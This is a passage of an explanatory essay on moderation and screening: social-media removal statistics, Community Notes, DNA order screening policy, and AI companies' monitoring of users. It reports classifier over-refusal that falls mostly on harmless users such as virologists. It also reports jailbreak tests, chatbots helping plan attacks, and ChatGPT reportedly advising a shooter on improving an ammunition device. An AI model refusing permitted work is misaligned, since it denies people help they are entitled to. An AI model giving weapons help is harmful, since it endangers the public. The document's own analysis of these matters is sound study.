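Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, meaning that its systems were right about practically every post. A system can achieve this and still miss almost half of all violations, because nearly all posts are harmless and it is right about those simply by leaving them up. In the invented example, the high threshold gives the correct answer for 99.9% of posts. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for measuring how well a system finds something rare.

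The differences in recall are too large to accept without question. YouTube reported nearly perfect recall for advertisements and almost zero for other videos, which suggests that it calculated the two figures differently. Trujillo and colleagues also compared the platforms' reports with the individual decisions they must submit to a public database. Excluding ads, YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other measures taken on its own initiative under its terms, but submitted only 170,000 to the database. X marked nearly all its submitted decisions as involving no automation, which the researchers consider implausible because it had usually acted on the day the content appeared.

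Human review is a small part of moderation on some platforms. Social Media Today (2026) reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

### Why appeals give a distorted picture

In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU, 19.3 million of them automatically. Users filed 2.25 million complaints about removals, and Facebook restored 786,034 items. Dividing restored items by complaints gives an apparent error rate of 35%, while dividing them by removals gives 3.3%. Both figures are approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals. The true rate probably lies between them.

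Dividing by complaints tends to overstate the problem, because people whose posts clearly broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Dividing by removals tends to understate it, because many people never notice a removal, don't think it worth contesting or have given up on the platform. The complaint system may also put them off. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes a preliminary finding that Meta's appeal mechanisms do not meet the law's requirements. If the one-in-ten estimate from Meta's samples applied to Facebook in the EU, about 2.4 million of the removals would have been wrong, three times as many as Facebook restored.

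Restored posts are an imperfect measure even of the mistakes that users contest. Meta notes that some restored posts were not errors and that some errors are never restored. Restoration rates also vary greatly by subject. For every 100 complaints, Facebook restored 94 items in its cybersecurity category but only 12 in hateful conduct. The software may be much worse at moderating cybersecurity posts, or reviewers may be more willing to reverse a decision about a suspicious link than one about an insult.

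Outside reviewers see an even more unusual set of cases, because only people who care enough to pursue a dispute bring one. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases in which it could examine the content. It overturned 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave a reported post up. These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary decisions, but they show that platforms make many mistakes in both directions and that a second review by the same company does not catch all of them.

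### YouTube in 2020 and Meta in 2025

Two companies have changed how readily they remove content and published the results. When the COVID-19 pandemic kept YouTube's reviewers at home in 2020, the company had to choose between removing too little and removing too much. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* quotes the company as saying it chose to remove too much because "responsibility is our top priority".

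| | First quarter of 2020 | Second quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The removal totals come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the reinstatements from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. Removals almost doubled while reinstatements roughly quadrupled, so the extra removals were probably less accurate than the earlier ones, as expected when a platform starts removing videos on weaker evidence.

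The software was fast, however. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020) cites YouTube's figure that 44% of the videos removed that quarter had never been viewed. YouTube still planned to bring back more human review that September. It had the staff to do so because the change had lasted only months, and a platform that had dismissed its reviewers would have found it harder.

In January 2025, by contrast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's automated filters would focus on illegal and severe violations, and that Meta would mostly wait for user reports before acting on other violations. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him as saying that the filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content". Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024, excluding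 large spam attacks, were mistakes.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company then raised thresholds, switched off some systems that made too many mistakes and sometimes required several layers of review. Mistakes in the United States fell by half within a few months. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the reduction had passed 75%.

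Some of this improvement came from Meta removing fewer posts. The number of mistakes is the number of removals multiplied by the share that are wrong. If precision had risen from 85% to 90%, for example, mistakes per removal would have fallen by only a third, so Meta would also have had to remove over 60% fewer posts to reduce mistakes by 75%. SMEX argued at the time that Meta was simply looking for fewer violations. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites a study by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025.

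Meta's main evidence that removing less did little harm is prevalence, its estimate of how much of what people view breaks the rules. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, but bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content had reached 0.20–0.21%, roughly three times the level before the change.

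The new policy clearly spared many harmless posts, but it is hard to say how much of that increase it caused. Meta gives other reasons for the later rises, including violent events in the news and changes in how reviewers label samples, and only Meta has the data.

### Community Notes

Users can also do some of the moderation. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write Community Notes that correct a misleading post or add missing context, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. An algorithm then selects which notes everyone sees. The post stays up, and readers can ignore the note. Community Notes therefore intervene less than any step on the scale of intervention, and if a note helps readers judge for themselves, it may add to their autonomy.

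X originally displayed notes by majority rule, which allows the larger political camp to decide. It later adopted a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. The algorithm predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = *m* + *r* + *n* + (*v* × *w*)

Here *m* is a constant that reflects how favourable ratings are overall, *r* is higher for raters who tend to be generous, and *n* is higher for notes that people like regardless of viewpoint. In the last term, *v* is the rater's position on a viewpoint scale and *w* is the note's position. Their product raises the predicted rating if *v* and *w* have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

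Nobody has to declare a political view. The software estimates all these values together by fitting its predictions to past ratings as closely as possible. It also penalises large values, so that a few ratings are less likely to produce extreme ones. A note appears if its own term, *n*, is high enough.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes as 1 (helpful) or 0 (unhelpful). Ninety are on the left (*v* = −1) and ten on the right (*v* = 1). For simplicity, *m* is 0.3, nobody is unusually generous, and there is no penalty for large values. The left's average rating of a note must then equal 0.3 + *n* − *w*, and the right's must equal 0.3 + *n* + *w*. Adding the two equations shows that *n* is the average of the two camps' averages, minus 0.3.

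| | Helpful according to the left | Helpful according to the right | Helpful according to all 100 | *w* | *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 100% | 20% | 92% | −0.4 | 0.3 |

Note B would do better under majority rule, but with a threshold of 0.4 for *n*, only note A appears. Another 900 enthusiastic raters from the left would not help note B, because the model would attribute their high ratings to viewpoint. Its supporters would have to persuade more people on the right.

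Requiring agreement between camps could let through a false note that both sides believe, and may keep an accurate note that one side dislikes from ever appearing. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), which examines X's change of algorithm, points out that polarising posts seem less likely to receive a note that wins broad agreement. These may be the posts where a correction matters most. Accounts could also try to manipulate the system by building up a rating history that places them in the other camp. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) aims for a version of the model that resists manipulation and needs fewer ratings.

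Where notes do appear, they seem to reduce the spread of misleading posts. Research cited in the same study of X's algorithm found that posts with a displayed note receive fewer reposts and that their authors are more likely to delete them. However, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found that public correction did not detectably reduce how much misleading material people posted afterwards. It compared people whose posts received a public note between October 2022 and June 2024 with similar people whose posts had only a proposed note that never appeared.

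Notes are also bound to be slower than automatic removal. YouTube's software could delete a video before anyone watched it, but a note can appear only after someone has seen the post, written a correction and attracted raters from both camps. By then many people may have read the post. Setting the threshold for agreement also involves a tradeoff, because a lower one would get more notes out sooner but let more partisan ones through.

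Language models increasingly help to draft notes, but they don't speed up the rating. If drafts multiply faster than raters, each draft will get less attention, and the shortage will move from writers to raters. The arrangement still appeals to those who want people to stay in charge, because AI proposes a correction and users decide whether it appears. Users' control is limited, however, because the company chooses the algorithm and the threshold. Meta began testing its own version in the United States in early 2025, and the Oversight Board has agreed to advise it on expanding the programme worldwide.

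### Where the comparison with catastrophic misuse breaks down

A platform that wrongly keeps a post can usually limit the damage by removing it later, although some harm may already be done and copies may survive elsewhere. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading, so a system that catches only 52% of violations may be tolerable for nudity but would be inadequate if each missed case could start a pandemic.

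If missing a real attack were a million times as bad as wrongly stopping a harmless person, the threshold rule would mean stopping anyone with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being an attacker. That could include a large part of the population, and few people would accept it unless the measure were as mild as a second look at a laboratory order.

Operators would also know much less about how well such a system works. Meta trains its classifiers on thousands of human decisions, tests a new one by logging what it would have done before letting it act, and then tracks appeals. There have been far too few attempts at catastrophic misuse to train or test anything this way. An operator could count false alarms by investigating them, but could only guess what share of real plots the system missed.

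Moderation by users does not transfer easily either. Community Notes relies on readers who can see a public claim and judge the correction, but volunteers can't review a plot that is kept secret, and asking thousands of them to assess instructions for making a virus would spread the instructions.

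## Screening DNA orders

A company that sells synthetic DNA can check an order before shipping it. If it stops a harmless order, it can apologise and ship it a little later, so it can be more suspicious than a social media platform. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the checks to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Companies began to screen orders on their own initiative, and the US government's first guidance, in 2010, was also voluntary.

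### Why DNA is a chokepoint

To order synthetic DNA, a customer sends a supplier a sequence of letters, each standing for a base, and a machine assembles the matching molecule from chemicals. Scientists use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and cancer treatments and for much ordinary research. It could also help someone build a virus, which is little more than genetic code in a protein shell. The virus that causes COVID-19 has only about 30,000 bases, compared with 3 billion in the human genome.

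IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy published by an American think tank, describes a comparison of more than 200 points at which somebody could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets. DNA orders came out best. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires synthetic DNA, and an order reveals what the customer wants as well as who the customer is, whereas an order for pipettes reveals almost nothing about its purpose. Long pieces of DNA are also hard to make well. Only about 200 companies sell them, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU. (The strategy's authors work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds DNA screening, so they have a stake in the ranking.)

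Screening DNA orders does not stop people from buying live pathogens. Larry Wayne Harris, for example, ordered live plague bacteria, which required no synthetic DNA. IFP considers live pathogens about as important a chokepoint as DNA orders.

### One order from start to finish

When a university biologist orders a gene of 1,000 bases, the supplier first confirms who the biologist is, which may involve checking the university, past publications and sanctions lists. Software then compares the order with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA that help make a pathogen or toxin dangerous. It examines the order in overlapping windows. If each window is 50 bases long, the gene has 951 of them.

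Most orders match nothing and go straight into production. If there is a match, a specialist works out what the sequence does. Many matches are harmless, because biotechnologists routinely use parts of viruses, such as a genetic switch from the common cytomegalovirus. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), the 2024 US framework let suppliers exempt matching sequences that posed no known risk.

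If the specialist is still concerned, the supplier can ask what the DNA is for and whether the laboratory has permission to work with it. It then ships the order or refuses it, and may report the customer. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a guide from the US health department, recommends that everyone involved in transferring a sequence of concern keep a record. If something goes wrong, investigators can then use the records to trace the DNA to a buyer.

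### Checking an order without seeing it

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that compares DNA orders with a list of dangerous sequences while keeping both secret. Sending each order to whoever keeps the list would be easier, but it would reveal sequences that are often trade secrets. Publishing the list would show attackers which sequences experts fear most.

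The system cuts the order into short pieces and turns each into a code, using a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse. The same calculation has already turned the dangerous sequences into codes, so identical pieces give identical codes. A computer could still uncover the order by trying possible pieces until one produced the right code, so SecureDNA adds a secret key that neither the supplier nor the database holds. Separate computers, called keyservers, apply the key without seeing the DNA.

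A simplified version uses powers. Let *M* be a number that stands for a piece of DNA, *b* a random number chosen by the supplier, and *k* the secret key. The supplier sends *M*^*b* to the keyserver, which raises it to the power *k* and sends it back. The supplier then undoes its own step by taking the *b*-th root:

((*M*^*b*)^*k*)^(1/*b*) = *M*^*k*

If *M* is 2, *b* is 3 and *k* is 5, the supplier sends 8, gets back 32,768 and takes the cube root, which is 32, or 2^5. The keyserver receives only the 8. With such small numbers, *M* and *b* could be guessed from the 8, so the real system uses a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards. The supplier sends the final code to the database, which holds only codes and reports whether any of them matches it.

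Anyone who stole the key could eventually decode both the orders and the list, so the developers divide the key among several keyservers. If the system needs any three of five keyservers, it keeps working when two fail, and a thief would have to break into three before the key shares next change, perhaps two weeks later. The database also signs a dated certificate that a supplier can use to prove it screened an order, without showing anyone the order.

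The screening list is designed so that nobody has to know all of it. This secrecy lets scientists add a newly discovered threat without publicizing it, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. When Meta wrongly banned a cartoon, it learned of the mistake because users could see what had been removed and appeal. A biologist whose DNA order matched a secret entry would have much less information to appeal with.

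### Errors, time and cost

The developers tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 pieces of DNA, 67 million bases in all, that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers.

| Result | Share of sequences |
|---|---|
| No match | 96% |
| Match already known to be harmless, so no flag | 2.6% |
| Flagged but allowed | 0.91% |
| Denied | 0.41% |

They found no random false alarms, since every denied sequence came from a pathogen closely related to the hazard it matched. But a customer who orders a dangerous sequence is not necessarily dangerous. The roughly 600 denied pieces had presumably gone to ordinary scientists, in which case nearly all the denials were false positives, as the base-rate formula predicts when real attackers are extremely rare. These false positives are tolerable here because a laboratory with the right permissions can show them and get its DNA.

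The workload also looks manageable. Baum and colleagues estimate that SecureDNA would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide, whereas Bostrom's monitoring stations might have to check millions of people. The test could not show how many real threats the system would miss, because it used only DNA that suppliers had been willing to make.

Sequence screening is fast and cheap. A typical search takes less time than loading most web pages. The prototype's servers cost about $8,000 a year and can handle ten billion bases, which works out to less than a tenth of a cent for a gene of 1,000 bases.

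Checking customers is slower, because people still do much of it by hand. IFP cites a study in which a check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, at similar or better accuracy. For a typical gene order of $70 to $210, AI assistance would reduce the cost of the check from 7–20% of the price to less than 2%. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes that following up a flagged order costs €100, and calls its cost estimates conservative. If 1.3% of orders needed a follow-up, as the SecureDNA test might suggest, the average order would cost €1.30 more, and biologists whose orders were flagged would have to wait for the follow-up.

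### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening a firmer condition of federal research money. The terms appear in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats. Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, and the same applies to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A certified supplier has to:

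- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that carry the bases), using a service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. This fits NTI's date of October 2027 for the rules to be fully in force. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that the 2024 framework was already set to lower the threshold from 200 nucleotides to 50 in October 2026. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who helped develop SecureDNA, welcomes the policy but objects that it leaves shorter pieces unchecked. SecureDNA checks pieces as short as 30 nucleotides.

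The larger change is that NIST will now test the suppliers, which vouched for their own compliance under the old framework. It will try to get test orders past their checks, and it will also set standards and maintain the list of sequences. A university that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

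Two provisions go beyond checking purchases. Verified screening services must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified service has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. SecureDNA's design also makes the database's answer binding on a benchtop machine, though only advisory for a supplier. Blocking jobs in this way is a small, specialised case of what an AI guardian would do.

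The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, although about a quarter of US research on human pathogens receives no federal money. It also does not cover machines already in laboratories. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in the *Science* report that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange those machines but does not require it. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy of Stanford University warns that the agency has a lot to do in a short time. A later president could also revise the policy.

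### A law for everyone

Congress could close some of these gaps. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would cover everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, whoever pays for the research. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January 2026. A House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and sent to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills were still pending in November. Unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

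Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compare the American measures with those elsewhere:

| Measure | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Federally funded researchers and their suppliers | In stages until October 2027 |
| US bill S. 3741 | All suppliers to US customers | Pending |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
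| UK screening guidance | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |
| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Public and private suppliers | Stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms |

The EU proposal allows fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. S. 3741 would cap damages at $750,000 for an organisation and $500,000 for an individual. A large supplier could easily afford that, but it could also lose its certificate of compliance. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* contains no penalties, but the British government has since named mandatory screening a priority.

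RAND Europe estimated that in the EU, voluntary guidance would produce net benefits of €193 million a year, requiring screening as a condition of research funding about €1.1 billion, and a law that applies to everyone about €4.6 billion. If the proportions were similar in the United States, the new policy would produce about a quarter of the net benefits of a general law. The totals are much less certain than the ranking, because most of the benefit comes from preventing attacks and accidents whose probability nobody knows. Sentinel Bio also helped to fund RAND's research.

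National rules can affect companies abroad. Mehta and Hopkins put the American share of purchases at 30% to 40%, and foreign companies that want those customers have to meet American standards. IFP mentions a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

### How far screening is from success

Sentinel Bio has set four targets for 2030, which make a convenient measure of progress.

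| Target | Recent evidence |
|---|---|
| More than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers | 69 of more than 700 companies screen in a way that outsiders can identify |
| Attackers cannot easily tell which companies might let an order through | Uncertain, and public lists of approved suppliers could make it harder |
| DNA remains cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers | Sequence checks cost almost nothing, customer checks $1 to $14 |
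| 90% of companies recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests | 2 of 38 refused to ship in the MIT test |

The count of 69 comes from *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group committed to screening, account for 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. Both figures can be right, because a few large companies make most of the DNA and some companies screen without advertising it. The number of companies matters more for security than their share of production, because an attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen.

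Membership in the consortium is also a poor guide to screening performance, since members did about as badly as non-members in the MIT test. IFP says that experts disputed the test's methods but that unpublished studies reached the same general conclusion. Researchers have also found that AI-designed sequences could get past screening tools, which their makers then improved.

Critics often argue that one company that doesn't screen makes all the others' efforts pointless. IFP replies that screening can also deter people and expose them to the police. Its example is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for finding stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a car thief has to avoid arrest repeatedly, whereas someone planning mass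 murder may care only about succeeding once.

A simple model shows how much depends on what happens after a refusal. Let *c* be the share of companies that screen, *e* the share of dangerous orders that those companies catch, and *r* the chance that a caught attacker gives up or is arrested. If attackers choose companies at random and keep trying until they succeed or stop for good, the chance that one eventually gets the DNA is

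*A* = (1 − *ce*) / (1 − *ce*(1 − *r*))

With *e* at 90%, Sentinel Bio's target, the results are:

| Companies that screen | Nobody stops after a refusal | Half stop | All stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 55% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 28% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 10% |

Refusals alone only delay a persistent attacker, which helps explain why Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want better ways of passing warnings to the police. In the middle column, each further increase in coverage helps more than the last. This agrees with IFP's finding that patchy screening achieves almost nothing and that the benefit rises quickly once coverage exceeds 50% or 60%.

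Even full coverage would fall well short of the near-total interception that Bostrom thinks a sufficiently dangerous technology would require. The model leaves out people who don't order for fear of being caught, and those who get the DNA but can't use it, so the real danger is lower than it appears from the table. IFP presents screening as a way to gain time while better defences, such as vaccines, become available. Monrad and colleagues accept that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, and that screening as a whole may become less robust than they had hoped.

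### Why so many people support it

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. Other signers included Nobel laureates, security experts from both American parties and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) also lists former White House officials.

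Some of this support is self-interested. DNA companies that already screen would like their competitors to bear the same cost. The AI executives were asking for a rule that mostly binds another industry and would make dangerous advice from a chatbot harder to act on. But screening also avoids much of what people dislike about surveillance. Most people never order DNA, so the checks do not affect them. Customers reveal a sequence and a professional identity, not their conversations or movements. A specialist at the supplier can hear a customer's explanation before the company decides whether to fill the order, and elected legislators can change the rules.

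These advantages depend on keeping the system narrow. Automatic refusal by benchtop machines already takes some decisions away from specialists. But Gronvall warns that a policy focused on synthetic DNA could be too narrow and neglect other ways of altering pathogens. Widening the checks to cover those methods might protect more people, but a system widened too far would no longer be the modest measure that so many groups agreed to support.

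### Cost, capture and privacy

Critics of mandatory screening usually object that it burdens research. Esvelt expects the new policy to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers, and an institution that can lose its funding over one researcher's mistake may add extra precautions. Supporters reply that the benefits are larger. A British study published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and cited by IFP estimated £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent, and Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, expect a similar result in the United States. According to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), the British government invited the Centre to present the study to officials. These estimates depend on guesses about rare disasters, so the low cost per order is probably the stronger reply. S. 3741 would also let suppliers review established universities faster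 and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products.

Mehta and Hopkins take seriously the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry's largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Large suppliers can absorb compliance costs that might drive out small competitors. Franz and colleagues argue that uniform standards would instead help small suppliers, because free screening tools exist and careful companies would no longer lose business to careless ones. Their argument is convincing for sequence checks but weaker for customer checks, which cost more and which small companies still often do by hand. Public standards and affordable shared services would help these companies.

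Privacy is harder to settle. Cryptography can hide a sequence from the database, but the supplier still knows the sequence and the customer. IFP wants researchers to prove their legitimacy once and use the same credential with every supplier and with AI services. That would save money and might reveal suspicious patterns across companies, but it could also create a detailed record of each scientist's work. S. 3741 would exempt customer information in certain submissions from public records requests. That would protect trade secrets from competitors, but a scientist whose harmless order ends up in an FBI file would also need limits on how long the FBI can keep the information and how else it can be used.

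## AI companies that watch and report their users

A DNA supplier learns about a project only when the customer is ready to order, while a chatbot company may learn about it months earlier, when the customer is still asking questions and perhaps still deciding what to do. The chatbot company therefore has more time to prevent an attack, but much weaker evidence that one will happen. It also sees far more of its customers' lives, because people tell chatbots things they would never tell a supplier.

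### From a refusal to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company behind ChatGPT handles suspected violence. OpenAI trains the model to refuse to give instructions or planning help that could enable an attack, while still discussing violence for historical or educational reasons. Refusals sometimes fail, so automated systems also look for warning signs in what users write and do. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and the kind of matching Meta uses to find copies of banned images. US investigators showed that refusals can fail when they got four chatbots to help plan attacks.

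Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review, or decide that the user broke the rules, in which case OpenAI tries to close all of that user's accounts immediately. The user can appeal. Most cases end there, but a few go to investigators who assess the overall risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

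Unlike a ban, which an appeal can reverse, a police visit can't be undone, and OpenAI describes no way for a user to contest a referral to the police.

### Blocking help with biological weapons

Some companies do not rely on the model alone to refuse requests about biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained separate classifiers to check both what users ask and what the model answers. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and a language model turned it into a large number of training examples. The classifier for answers checks them as the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the model, the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

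In return, the system refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and used 23.7% more computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a later version that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed much less computing power. This version runs a lightweight check on every exchange and a more computationally demanding one only on those that look suspicious.

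These rates amount to about 3,800 and 500 refusals per million requests. Most of the 500 are probably still mistakes. If ten of the million requests came from people who wanted a weapon, and the classifiers caught all ten, the other 490 refusals, or 98%, would affect harmless people.

The average also doesn't show which users are refused most often. A request for a soup recipe will almost never trigger a classifier for biological weapons, but a virologist's questions might do so every day. If 1% of requests concerned the relevant parts of biology, and only those requests were refused, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that one in twenty of them was refused.

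Companies therefore make exceptions for some experts. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program, which offers a less restricted model to institutions once OpenAI confirms they have good biosafety and security controls. The model gives more detail about research that could be used for either medicine or weapons, but still does not help make weapons. Anthropic's safety policy at the time also allowed the company to give trusted users a version with fewer safeguards.

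Vetting judges the person asking rather than the question, much as customer checks do for DNA orders. It probably works best for large, established laboratories and worst for independent researchers or small universities in poor countries. It also offers little protection against a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would presumably have passed most vetting.

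### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

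OpenAI explained this decision on 26 February, in a letter to Canada's AI minister from its vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. *Closing the Reporting Gap*, by Van Dort, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts, which described scenarios involving gun violence.

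The software had therefore worked, and so many people had looked at the case that carelessness seems an unlikely explanation. The failure came at the last step, when the reviewers applied the company's rule and concluded that the danger did not meet its threshold, so better detection would not have changed the outcome.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its referral criteria. The company had made them more flexible because someone planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot. If OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it under the new criteria.

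O'Leary wrote only 16 days after the shooting, so this work apparently began before it. But nothing in the letter indicates that OpenAI reviewed again the accounts it had closed under the stricter rule. If it had, it might have reported this one in time. When a company loosens its criteria, it would make sense to re-examine at least the borderline cases it has already decided.

The ban did not stop the shooter from using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Banning a user without telling the police may even make matters worse, because the ban alerts the user and can prevent the company from seeing what that person does next. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users, regular reviews of the automated thresholds and a direct point of contact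 with Canadian police.

Refusal may have failed as well. According to The Canadian Press, the magazine Mother Jones, quoting unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made and later advised her on improving it.

Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented an attack the following February. Police might have found no crime and no grounds to act. It is also odd to call a danger eight months away imminent. OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk, so its statement that it would now refer the account implies that it reads "imminent" much more broadly than before.

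### The lawsuits

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Victims' families had already filed seven lawsuits in a federal court in California by September, when *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reported another 30, from plaintiffs who included teachers and students. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, attributes the new cases to OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month, the province itself sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

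OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the families' and witnesses' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A defendant has obvious reasons to prefer another court, but the argument has some force, since a referral only helps if those institutions can act on it. OpenAI has been less willing to submit to British Columbia's privacy commissioner. In October it asked the province's Supreme Court to review the commissioner's order for documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

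On 3 December 2026, California judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT be released on 8 December, except for those about weapons and explosives. Corley said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The cases are therefore about the chatbot's behavior as well as the failure to call the police.

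OpenAI had also argued that the US Stored Communications Act prevented the release, but Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act generally forbids communication providers to give customers' messages to the government, except in emergencies that threaten someone's life. If courts eventually decide that the Act does not cover chatbots, Americans will have less legal protection for what they tell a chatbot than for what they write in an email. The Act would then not stop a company from reporting its chatbot users even when it does not believe there is an emergency.

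### The user who said he was joking

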